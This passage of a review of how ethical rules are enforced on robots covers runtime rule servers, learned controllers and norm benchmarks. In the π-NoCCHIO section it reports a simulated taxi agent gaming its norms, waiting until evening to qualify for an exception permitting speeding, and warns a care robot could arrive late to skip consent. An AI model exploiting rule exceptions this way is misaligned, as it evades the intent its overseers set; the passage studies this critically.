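6. The robot's own planning software carries out these tasks ahead of anything else it had planned.

The server holds the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model made of if-then updates to stored values. Engineers can check this model before deployment, for instance to confirm that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. They can then run the same model during operation, which avoids rewriting the checked rules in another language and the errors that could introduce. The model also contains some of the thresholds for vague words, such as 26°C or above for a room that is "too warm".

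Like the governor for Parkinson's patients, this software can start an action that the robot wasn't planning. If no rule's conditions are true, it leaves the robot's ordinary mission alone. De Sanctis and colleagues call such a state "ethics-respectful", assuming that the rules are complete. They acknowledge that if a rule is missing, the robot can mistreat someone without the Enforcer correcting it, and they classify such situations as "ethics-disregarding".

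### Changing the rules while the robot runs

The rules are in a separate file from the robot's other software, so an engineer can upload a new version to the server without stopping the robot. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, or flies home if a person is nearby. If the temperature is also above 35°C, which the rule treats as evidence of a fire, the rule requires nothing. In a heatwave that threshold would be too low, and a fire service could raise it without changing the flight software.

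A rule that uses a new condition or action takes more work, because an engineer must also change the Monitor or the Executor, which translate between the rules and the robot. For example, to add a rule about a patient's tears, an engineer would first have to make the Monitor detect them.

The researchers loaded a different set of rules into the server for each experiment, but neither paper reports a test in which the rules changed during a task. If a new version cuts the limit from five minutes to two when the robot has already spent three trying to wake a patient, it could be unclear whether the robot is late unless someone has decided this in advance. A new version also needs the same checks as the old one, and a hurried engineer may be tempted to skip them because uploading is so easy.

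### Accuracy, delay and scaling

For the main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases, each with random values for the conditions in the nine rules and a list of the obligations that should follow. A program on a Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot, sent the values over Wi-Fi to the enforcement software on a workstation and recorded the instructions it returned. The instructions matched the expected obligations in every case.

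The absence of failures in 750 random cases is strong evidence that the software follows its rules. If each case had a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{750}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.4%. But this limit applies only to cases generated the same way, and the conditions in a patient's day don't combine at random.

The mean delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its instruction was 76.1 milliseconds, with a range of 63 to 104.

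| Source of the delay | Mean (ms) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the rules | 1.7 | 2% |
| Other work by the Enforcer | 41.9 | 55% |
| Monitor, Executor, messages and network | 32.5 | 43% |

The ethical reasoning therefore takes almost none of the time. De Sanctis and colleagues suspect that the Enforcer is slow partly because they wrote it in Python, so better engineering could probably shorten the delay.

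A powerful workstation enforced the rules, and the Turtlebot's own computer only ran the test program. So although the paper calls the Turtlebot a "worst-case" choice because its computer is weak, the result doesn't show how fast a robot could evaluate the rules on its own hardware. A robot that relies on a workstation needs a safe default for when the Wi-Fi drops. The paper also reports a mean of 0.113 milliseconds over 250 cases on a 2020 laptop. Rule evaluation alone took about 15 times that long on the workstation, so the intended figure is probably 0.113 seconds.

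To test larger sets of rules, they generated 110 artificial ones and ran 50 cases on each, 5,500 in total. The sets had 10 to 60 rules, with 2 to 20 clauses per rule (counting the usual response as a clause). The time $T$ to evaluate $n$ clauses grew roughly with the square of $n$:

$$T \propto n^{2.07}$$

Doubling the number of clauses makes evaluation take about four times as long. Part of this growth may occur because each exception in the rules repeats the conditions before it. Troquard and colleagues proved that translating a rule into logic can increase its size up to quadratically.

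Evaluating an artificial rule set close in size to the robot's nine rules took about 3 milliseconds. A set of 40 rules with 80 clauses, similar in size to a published set for a self-driving car, took 15 milliseconds. Sets of around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds, and by the same trend the largest set, with 1,200 clauses, would take roughly four seconds.

De Sanctis and colleagues consider such large sets unlikely in practice. That is reasonable for a rehabilitation robot, but less so for a car, which Censi and colleagues estimated would need about 200 rules. If each rule has two clauses, extrapolating the trend gives a processing time of about 0.4 seconds, which is too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

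### What 76 milliseconds means in practice

A robot that speaks 150 words a minute takes 400 milliseconds per word. If it is reading out a patient's glucose results when it detects an unauthorised visitor, it says less than a fifth of a word during the measured delay of 76 milliseconds. The tests supplied the conditions directly, so this delay excludes the time needed to recognise the visitor, which could easily be longer.

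For a moving robot, the delay adds to the stopping distance. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $a$, it stops after travelling

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{enforce}} + t_{\text{respond}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where the three times are for sensing the problem, evaluating the rules and getting the brakes to respond. At one metre per second, the average enforcement delay adds 7.6 centimetres and the longest adds 10.4. Suppose sensing takes 0.3 seconds, the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot slows by one metre per second every second. It then travels about 98 centimetres before stopping, and enforcement accounts for only 8% of that. Faster sensing or better brakes would help more.

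The robot may also have to finish part of its current task before changing its behaviour. De Sanctis and colleagues note that it can make the change safely only from a stable state. A robot carrying a hot meal might first have to put the tray down, which would take far longer than 76 milliseconds.

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that evaluates a rule's exceptions whenever the situation changes, instead of waiting for the rule's trigger. For example, if a user were undressed, the robot would already have selected its refusal before the user asked it to open the curtains. The paper reports no timings, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

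Autili and colleagues want robots to negotiate choices that the law leaves open, which takes longer than enforcing rules. In *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), pairs of real robots negotiated over a resource that both needed, based on their users' ethical preferences and circumstances. This took 0.67 seconds on average, about nine times the enforcement delay. That is fast enough to decide which robot takes the lift first, but the robots agreed in only a little over 73% of scenarios, so they would still need a rule for the rest.

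### Faithful execution of a faulty rule

As with S2, the expected answers came from the rules' own semantics, so a case can pass even if the rule is wrong.

Rule S1 appears to contain such an error. Suppose a patient who cares about privacy is ready to train and the room is too warm. The robot should ask whether it may keep the door open. But under the last exception, as published, the robot does nothing if permission "was not asked", so it never asks. Rules S1a and S1b apply only after it has asked, so the room stays too warm and nobody alerts the nurse.

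The word "not" is probably a mistake, and the working software may not contain it. But even if the software did contain it, it could still have matched all 750 expected answers.

Rule S5 has the same problem with nested exceptions as S2. The table shows what S5 requires when a patient isn't ready for her meal and is at risk of hypoglycaemia.

| The patient is | The robot must |
|---|---|
| Awake | Remind her to eat |
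| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wake her gently, and alert the nurse if this fails within five minutes |
| In REM sleep | Alert the nurse |

Reminding the patient to eat is a sensible start, but it is hard to see why the robot should alert the nurse to the risk at once only if the patient is in one particular stage of sleep. According to GSSI Robotics' project web page, *SLEEC@run.time*, the last exception whose condition is true takes precedence. On that reading, the robot would alert the nurse in all three cases. The code on the same page nests the exceptions instead, so a doctor who approved the rule from the summary would be approving behaviour that differs from the robot's.

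The tests also supplied "in REM sleep" as a fact. A real robot would have to infer it, presumably from the watch, and could get it wrong.

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the software always returned the system to an ethics-respectful state. Their test supports only the claim that it always sent the right instruction, because the program on the Turtlebot simulated the robot's actions, and whether encouraging a tired patient helps her depends on the patient. They acknowledge that the nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations and that they tested only one main hardware arrangement under controlled conditions. They plan to try other sets of rules and hardware arrangements.

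### The demonstration on a humanoid

They also connected the software to ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics, and had it follow rule S2. The pictures in GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package* show ARI presenting jumping jacks and push-ups, offering a choice on its screen and suspending the session. The software can therefore control a robot of the right type.

The demonstration covered one of the nine rules. The version on ARI doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't apply the five-minute limit in S5 that brings a nurse to a patient who won't wake up.

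### Measuring outcomes

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used the same kind of rule server as the rehabilitation study to override a simulated car's driving software, for example by braking when the gap to the vehicle ahead was too small. They then counted crashes, which provides the outcome data that the rehabilitation study leaves out.

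| Driving software | Crashes without enforcement | Crashes with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to drive well | 10 in 200 runs | 0 in 400 runs |
| Trained to crash | 200 in 200 runs | 1 in 400 runs |

The overall drop from 210 crashes to 1 is so large partly because half the cars were trying to crash. The first row is a better guide to ordinary use, and enforcement still did better there. In the one crash with enforcement, the software could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so it detected the vehicle in its own lane too late.

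Bombarda and colleagues also measured how far the cars travelled, and found that enforcement could sharply reduce the distance, an effect that timing tests would miss. Their most cautious rule made the car brake whenever the gap would be too small if the car were at top speed and the vehicle ahead were stationary. On a single-lane road, with one decision a second, the well-trained software covered an average of 970 metres in 100 seconds without enforcement. Under the cautious rule it never crashed but covered only 80 metres, partly because it tended to slow to a halt once it had no vehicle in view. Enforcing the ordinary safe distance, along with a rule to speed up when the road ahead was clear, raised the average to 1.44 kilometres, also without a crash.

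## What changes when the robot's controller is learned?

In the highway tests, rules corrected driving software that had learned its behaviour in training. Such software is hard to correct directly. A BDI agent selects a plan because one of its written rules applies, so an engineer can find that rule and change it. A learned controller is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. No single number represents the ban on filming in bathrooms, so an engineer can't look the ban up or edit it. A proof about the written rules also doesn't establish what the network will do.

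Rules can still influence a learned controller. Engineers can build them into its training and its choice of actions, place a filter between the controller and the motors, or, if the controller is a model that reads text, include the rules in its input.

### Keeping duties apart from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. An engineer could try to make the agent ethical by subtracting from its reward for violations, but a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty, as it can in a self-driving car that adds up weighted violations.

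For this reason, Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against treating violations as deductions from the reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, raises the related objection that reward values determine how moral conflicts are resolved, without anyone having decided how they should be. An agent might stop prioritizing rescue when the risk of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, just because of how its rewards add up. Both theses therefore keep the agent's duties separate from its rewards.

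### The agent on the bridge

Dargasz built an agent that reasons explicitly about its duties and uses trained networks to carry them out. The agent has to deliver a package across a river in a simulated grid world. People wander around, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone in by walking into them on the narrow bridge.

The agent can learn two defeasible rules:

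- $\delta_1$: a person is on the bridge $\Rightarrow$ do not push anyone in
- $\delta_2$: a person is in the water $\Rightarrow$ rescue that person

Before each move, it does the following:

1. It receives the relevant facts from the simulation, such as "a person is in the water".
2. Its reasoning unit finds the rules that apply.
3. For each duty, the unit works out which next moves would comply. If no move complies with both duties, they conflict.
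4. In a conflict, the higher-ranked rule prevails. If the rules have no ranking yet, the agent picks one at random so that it doesn't freeze.
5. If the remaining duty is a prohibition, the delivery network stays in control, but a guard network blocks any move whose risk score for pushing someone exceeds 0.8. If the duty is to rescue, a rescue network takes over.

The agent starts with no rules. A "moral judge" watches it and objects when it neglects a duty, naming the duty and the reason for it. The agent then adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time. In a real system the judge might be a group of stakeholders, but in these experiments it was a program with its own fixed rules. Over 100 practice runs, the program taught the agent both rules and a ranking that put rescue first.

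Dargasz compared the agent with a single network that had no explicit rules and was trained on one combined reward. An algorithm had weighted that reward so that moral duties would always come before the delivery.

| Agent and map | Deliveries in 1,000 runs | Rescues, out of runs with someone in the water | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, 7×7 grid | 1,000 | 631 of 631 | 44 |
| Reward-trained rival, 7×7 grid | 1,000 | 874 of 874 | 0 |
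| Reason-based, 9×9 grid | 1,000 | 568 of 577 | 40 |

The 44 pushes match the 44 runs in which the agent detected a conflict between its duties. It followed its ranking exactly, but the rival suggests that the pushes were avoidable. When someone blocked the bridge, the rival waited one step for the way to clear and still reached the swimmer in time. (It also had more people to rescue, because it had learned where one person always fell in and went there to wait. The reason-based agent had often finished its delivery by then, which ended the run.)

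Dargasz defends the ranking by saying that the judge didn't know how long a swimmer could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. That is a fair reason to use the ranking while those facts are unknown, but a less convincing reason to keep it permanently, because the ranking can't take probabilities into account even when somebody learns them. In another test, every run began with the conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 456 pushes in 1,000 runs and completed 761 rescues. When that chance rose to 30%, it made 450 pushes but completed only 413 rescues.

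### Sound reasons and bad moves

The agent's rules are explicit, but it learned what counts as obeying them from rewards, so two parties can apparently agree on every rule and its rank and still expect different conduct. The judge took the ban on pushing to mean staying off an occupied bridge, but the guard network had learned only to avoid the push itself, so the agent would follow someone closely across. The judge also wanted the agent to rescue the person who had fallen in first, while the rescue network sent it to the nearest one.

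A worse problem appeared when the map changed after training. Dargasz trained the agent in a world with two bridges, where someone always stood on the left one, and then moved that person to the right one. The agent made 438 pushes in 1,000 runs and detected no conflict. The rule against pushing was still in place, but the guard network's training had never included an obstacle on the right bridge, and it didn't flag the danger. A care robot could fail the same way after staff rearrange the furniture.

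Separate networks made repairs easier. With a retrained guard, the agent stopped pushing people but completed only 586 deliveries, because its delivery network kept directing it to the blocked bridge. After Dargasz retrained that network too, the agent completed all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone. On another pair of maps, moving the spot where people fell in cut the agent's rescues to 99 in 396 runs, and replacing only the rescue network fixed the problem. The rival did even worse after the same change, with 61 rescues in 791 runs, and needed new weights and complete retraining. On the 9×9 grid, calculating its weights took more than two hours and hadn't finished by then.

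### A taxi that waits for an excuse

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, decides whether a norm applies by using arguments from several stakeholders, each represented by a software model. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are an exception, and the police's model contains the counterargument that the exception fails if there is a parking space nearby. The software accepts every argument that is not attacked, rejects the arguments these defeat, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a parking space is nearby, the police's argument defeats the company's, and the norm applies.

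During training, this panel reports each violation to the agent. The agent learns two estimates for every action $a$ in situation $s$: the violations it can expect, $V(s,a)$, and the reward it can expect, $R(s,a)$. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the most rewarding of these:

$$A_V(s) = \arg\min_{a} V(s,a), \qquad a^*(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in A_V(s)} R(s,a)$$

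Suppose a customer is waiting beside a city road with a 50 km/h limit and a parking space nearby. Alcaraz gives these illustrative estimates:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. It could not be made to stop on the road while a lawful option remains, however large the reward. Like a rulebook, the method always produces a choice.

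Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10×10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi completed its task without a violation and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. It also learned to obey the speed limit when a simulated operator reimposed it at random. A version that tolerated one expected violation cut across a pavement for a higher reward.

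In one variant, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The norms allowed a taxi to speed if it was running late, and having a passenger in the evening counted as running late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed, which earned it the highest possible reward without breaking any norm.

Learned controllers pose a serious problem for anyone who writes exceptions into a robot's rules. A controller that looks up its rules uses an exception when the conditions happen to hold, but one trained to maximise a reward may learn to bring those conditions about. For example, if a care robot is allowed to skip asking for consent when a dose is overdue, it could learn to turn up late. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to limit it.

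During training, the taxi learned what violations were by committing them, and it took a random action at least 10% of the time so that it would keep exploring. This is harmless in a grid world but could hurt frail residents, so a care robot would have to do most of its learning in simulation. The stakeholders' models aren't needed after training, and Alcaraz suggests removing them to protect the stakeholders' private information and reconnecting them if investigators need to examine an accident. The operator can still switch some existing norms on or off, but the agent can't follow a new norm without further training.

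### A learned filter for robot arms

A filter leaves the controller unchanged and checks the controller's proposed actions. The ethical governor of 2009 checked them against written prohibitions. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that estimates risk with a neural network. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining such a network with explicit symbols or rules.

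The network is DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. It reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability $p$ that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score from $p$, the model's uncertainty and the variance of its two probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$:

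$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,\big(1 - \max(p,\,1-p)\big) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p,\,1-p)$$

If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise the governor moves it to a safe pose.

The formula doesn't make the governor more careful in any useful way when the model is in doubt, though it appears to. The variance is largest when the model is most certain, so the last two terms counteract each other. More importantly, $R$ always rises as $p$ rises, so any threshold on $R$ blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on $p$, and the two extra terms could be dropped.

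The symbolic half of the design is also underdeveloped. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe symbolic verification of the robot's obligations, but their published algorithm never checks the task against a written norm. Its only explicit rule is the comparison with the threshold.

They report these results for the classifier:

| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
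| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The classifier was about 73% accurate. It missed 33% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. If a robot arm's governor had the same error rates and the arm received 1,000 tasks, 50 of them unsafe, the governor would let about 16 unsafe tasks through and stop about 206 harmless ones. Roughly six out of seven alarms would be false, and staff who saw this would soon be tempted to switch the governor off.

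Even these rates may not carry over to robots. The 2,782 test items appear to be the fifth of the ETHICS descriptions set aside for validation, which describe everyday human conduct. The network's error on such unseen examples also rose during training while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising. The governor misses a third of unsafe cases, so it isn't the conservative safety filter the researchers describe.

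The robot-arm evaluation used simulated task descriptions, and trials on physical robots remain future work. Because the governor's only input is text, it gives "hand over the scissors" the same score whether an adult or a toddler is reaching for them, unless the description mentions the toddler.

### Can a model recognise bad manners?

Engineers increasingly use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to plan what a robot does. Anyone can give such a model a norm by typing it in ordinary language, without a formal rule language. It is less clear whether the model will then follow the norm, or whether it had already learned it in training.

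*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge appropriate robot behaviour. The benchmark contains 2,035 scenes from a robot's viewpoint (1,812 synthetic images and 223 photographs). In one task, the model judges whether a proposed action is appropriate. In the other, it chooses which of four marked places or paths are suitable, for instance to keep the robot out of a photographer's way. Human annotators determined the correct answers by majority vote.

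The main measure is Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the two labels equal weight. A model that labeled every action proper would be right about 63% of the time but score only about 39. The table shows some of the models tested.

| Model | Judging actions | Choosing places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 70.4 | 60.5 |
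| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9 | 56.0 |
| Humans | 89.6 | 84.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored best on actions but was still nearly 16 points behind people. Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model that researchers can run on their own computers, scored best on places, about 24 points behind people. Newer models may well do better.

GPT-5.5 mistakenly approved some actions and rejected others. In a pharmacy scene, it approved of a robot blocking children's hands as they reached for dangerous drugs, which the annotators considered too forceful. In a scene where a man was changing his clothes with the bedroom door open, it rejected discreet ways of protecting his privacy that the annotators approved of. Many parents would agree with the model that the robot should block the children's hands. Seven annotators with a background in AI did the formal labelling, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural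 diversity, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

The researchers also gave some models a written guide to the norms for the robot's role, such as teaching assistant. A language model drafted each guide and experts revised it. The guides covered topics such as distance, touch, privacy and timing. They raised the score of Doubao, a weaker commercial model, from 60.3 to 69.2, and that of GUI-G2, a small open model, from 61.9 to 68.0. They barely changed the scores of GPT-5.5 (72.4 to 72.2) and Claude 4.6 (72.0 to 72.2). The strongest models had probably already learned most of what the guides contained, so their remaining mistakes must have had other causes.

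### Does it act on what it knows?

Asking a model whether an action is proper reminds it that norms matter. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed that reminder by giving models an ordinary goal in a simulated scene, such as finding a friend's ball, and checking whether the resulting plan respected an unstated norm, such as staying out of other people's bedrooms. Every goal could be achieved with or without breaking the norm. The benchmark has 550 scenes covering 11 types of task, and the models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

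Without a reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A vague reminder, such as "please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Compliance with the norm on private rooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3% when the models were told the rule. The models could evidently comply in many cases where they hadn't done so unprompted.

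Stating a rule could also make a model worse at its task. When the models had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, stating the exact rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered the share of trials in which they were both polite and successful from 56.0% to 42.7%.

Zhao and colleagues tried further kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Text added to the task | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) | Both (%) |
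|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Reminder of a broad category | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Hint from a small model trained for the purpose | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The database, NormBank, holds more than 150,000 norms. Retrieving five of them barely helped, but describing the scene helped a great deal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is identifying which details of a scene matter, not a lack of general knowledge of norms. This fits the finding that Fang and colleagues' guides did little for the strongest models. In a rule-based robot, an ontology helps identify the relevant details, because an axiom connects the bedroom to the rule about private rooms.

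Two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. Nobody checked separately whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so poor retrieval could explain part of the result. Some of the "facts" were also strong hints. For example, the description for the private-room task included an instruction to consider whether to enter the bedroom even though the door was open, which comes close to stating the rule.

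### What each approach can guarantee

| Approach | What the design ensures | What depends on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based agent | It acts on the highest-ranked duty it has inferred | Whether its moves fulfil that duty |
| π-NoCCHIO, strict version | It chooses an action with the fewest expected violations | Whether its estimates are accurate |
| Governor for robot arms | It blocks every task that scores at or above the threshold | Whether dangerous tasks get high scores |
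| Rules as text | Nothing | Whether the model notices the rule, applies it and keeps to it |

A filter with written prohibitions, like the 2009 ethical governor, gives the strongest guarantee for a learned controller. It checks only the proposed action, so engineers can verify it without understanding the controller's network, and they don't have to verify it again when they retrain the network. The guarantee still depends on the facts the filter receives. If a bathroom were mislabelled, for example, the filter could allow an action that is prohibited in bathrooms.

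Rules given as text are the easiest to write and the least reliably enforced. NormAct suggests that telling a home robot to stay out of private rooms would make it much more likely to do so, but the models tested complied in only about seven in ten trials even when given the rule.

The case for symbolic rules is that people can inspect them and use them to set fixed limits. Dargasz's software can display the facts, duties and ranking behind each move, so an observer can see that the agent pushed someone because it ranked rescue higher. The judge can correct that ranking through feedback, whereas changing the priorities of the rival agent, which learned only from rewards, would mean changing its rewards and training it again. A prohibition can also hold regardless of the reward for breaking it. On one map, the rival learned to walk around its delivery point because a delivery would have ended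 the run before it could earn the reward for a rescue.

Learned judgement is most useful where nobody has written a suitable rule. The rival's one-step wait at the bridge was better than anything in the reason-based agent's ranking, and no one had programmed it. The scenes in RobotEQ range from weddings to greenhouses. A model that scores 74 on them, where people score 90, is unreliable, but it can help when a rulebook has no relevant entry. However, learned behaviour can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as it did when the person moved to the other bridge.

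A care home can use different approaches for different norms. It could enforce a few prohibitions outside the learned controller, for example by cutting power to the robot's camera in rooms marked private on the map. For a norm such as "be gentle with a frightened resident", nobody can list all the signs of fear or ways of being gentle, so the home would have to rely on a learned model and measure how often the model gets this wrong.

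## How can anyone test whether the rules make the robot ethical?

To measure how often a robot gets things wrong, a care home first has to decide what counts as wrong. It might want to know whether the robot follows its rules, whether the rules are good, or whether residents are better off because of them.

A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Suppose a rule requires the medicine robot to report every refusal to the nurse, and the robot always does. The rule still overrides competent residents who want privacy. The home could adopt a better rule that lets them keep a refusal private, but residents might still be worse off if staff relied on the robot and visited less often.

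| Question | Useful evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot follow its rules? | Test cases with known answers, proofs | Whether the rules are right |
| Are the rules good? | Review by the people affected and by experts | Whether the robot can apply them |
| Do people fare better? | Comparison of similar people with and without the rules | Which rule made the difference |

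The 750 test cases for the rehabilitation robot, for example, concern only rule-following.

### How researchers evaluated machines up to 2020

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 machines that explicitly take ethics into account. The survey covers software as well as robots, and includes unbuilt designs if they were described in enough detail to build. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about evenly between tests and proofs.

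A test needs a standard of correctness. The table shows the standards in the survey, with some systems that the survey classified under each.

| Method | Standard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Opinions of non-experts | Governor for Parkinson's patients | Opinions vary between cultures, and a majority can be wrong |
| Test | Opinions of experts | Principle that the Andersons derived from ethicists' judgments | Experts disagree, sometimes on fundamental issues |
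| Test | Laws | Rescue experiments with e-pucks and NAO robots | The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct |
| Proof | A formal specification | Consequence engine on a grid | Somebody must already have a correct specification |
| Informal | The reader's own judgment | Arkin's governor for armed drones | A few scenarios can't represent every situation |

The "laws" in the rescue experiments were presumably Asimov's, not actual legislation. Actual law has gaps too. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that most lies are legal, though people would be outraged by a robot that constantly deceived them. Public opinion is no more reliable, since much of the world accepted slavery a century and a half ago.

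One reason not to give up on evaluation is that people largely agree about ordinary conduct and rarely face extreme dilemmas, so designers can avoid much of the problem by limiting machines to mundane decisions. This argument is good for a robot that carries meals but weaker for one that carries medicine, because a refusal of medicine poses a real dilemma and care workers face refusals daily.

The survey also found no benchmarks, no agreement on the correct output and few datasets. Only about a quarter of the machines involved a real or simulated robot, and few papers came with source code, so other researchers could rarely repeat the work. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended collecting typical cases for each domain, with answers that experts in that domain agree on. RobotEQ and NormAct now provide shared cases for models that control robots, although the people who label such cases can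 still be wrong. The survey's figures predate later work such as SLEEC rules, so they don't show how thoroughly researchers evaluate machines today.

### Four experts review nine rules

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed their four SLEEC experts to check whether the rehabilitation robot's rules were good. They chose the experts by convenience sampling, which means recruiting suitable people who are easy to reach.

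Two members of the team interviewed each expert separately. For every rule, they asked whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether the team had linked it to the right ethical principles, and whether it had the right labels (social, legal and so on). At the end, they asked which rules were missing. The team revised the rules between interviews when all its members agreed on a change.

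The experts improved the rules. The last exception in S1, the rule for starting a training session, originally dealt with physical discomfort, but suggestions from two experts led to the question about the open door. One of them also proposed two more rules to handle the patient's answer, which another expert adjusted to remove inconsistencies. The interviews also produced S2a, the rule about complaints during exercise.

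Overall, the experts found the rules clear, correct and in line with the ethical concerns, and the last expert suggested only minor adjustments. That could mean the rules were good by then, or that the last expert was less critical than the others. The review did not remove the problems in the published versions of S1 and S2.

Reviewers can easily miss such problems when they read a rule as text, especially one with three nested exceptions. Showing them situations and the robot's responses instead would help, such as "she has finished her repetitions and is in pain, so the robot shows her the next exercise". A nurse could reject that response in seconds without knowing SLEEC rules.

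### Is consent a matter of autonomy or law?

The experts' dispute about consent concerned the exception in S3, the rule on sharing a patient's data. De Sanctis and colleagues had originally linked this exception to the patient's autonomy. Two experts agreed, but a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view. The fourth pointed out that the rule involves two people, the patient and the person asking, so the team added notes on which of them each principle concerns.

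The robot behaves the same way on either view, so testing whether it follows the rules cannot show which view is right. The reason for a rule matters when somebody wants to change it. Suppose a new law lets insurers see patients' data without consent. The centre can drop the exception for insurers if it exists only to satisfy the law, but if it also protects autonomy, the centre still has a reason to ask the patient first.

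The two views are compatible, because legislators may require consent to give people control over their own information. Recording both reasons would have been safer than choosing one. A vote among four experts is a poor way to decide what a rule is for, and the published transcripts are more useful to a future editor than the final label because they preserve the disagreement.

### Measuring how people fare

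Even a rule that every reviewer approves could turn out badly for patients. To find out, researchers would need to compare patients whose robot follows the rules with similar patients whose robot doesn't. Comparing patients who have a robot with patients who have none wouldn't be enough, because any benefit might come from the extra reminders or company rather than the rules. It would also be hard to justify giving anyone a robot with no ethical rules, so a fair trial might compare two defensible sets of rules.

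Serious harm is rare, which makes such trials slow. Suppose 4% of medicine refusals lead to harm under the old rules, and researchers hope that new rules halve this to 2%. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates, a standard formula gives the number of refusals needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

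If each group has ten refusals a week, the trial takes more than two years. It takes longer if a few residents account for most of the refusals, because refusals by the same resident are not independent. Checking 750 combinations of conditions on a workstation is much quicker, which helps explain why engineers start there.

The researchers also have to decide what "better" means. If the new rules lead to more missed doses but residents feel more respected, someone has to weigh health against autonomy, because the trial can only measure the size of each effect.

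### Grading an autonomous weapon

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman, proposes combining several kinds of evidence into a grade for autonomous weapons, called an autonomy readiness level. The grade is meant to help testers, commanders and operators decide whether to deploy a weapon on a particular kind of mission. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, and Skinner and Hoffman work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

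The method starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can prove directly. A knowledge graph, here a network of linked claims and evidence, breaks this claim into five, one for each US Department of Defense principle for responsible AI that the weapon must follow. Developers then split these into smaller claims that observations can support, for example that a drone's sensors distinguish military vehicles from taxis.

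This makes a vague claim much easier to investigate, but the links in the graph need support as well as the claims at the bottom. Even if the weapon satisfies all five principles, it acts ethically only if the principles cover everything that matters, and observing the weapon cannot establish that they do.

The grade depends on three components.

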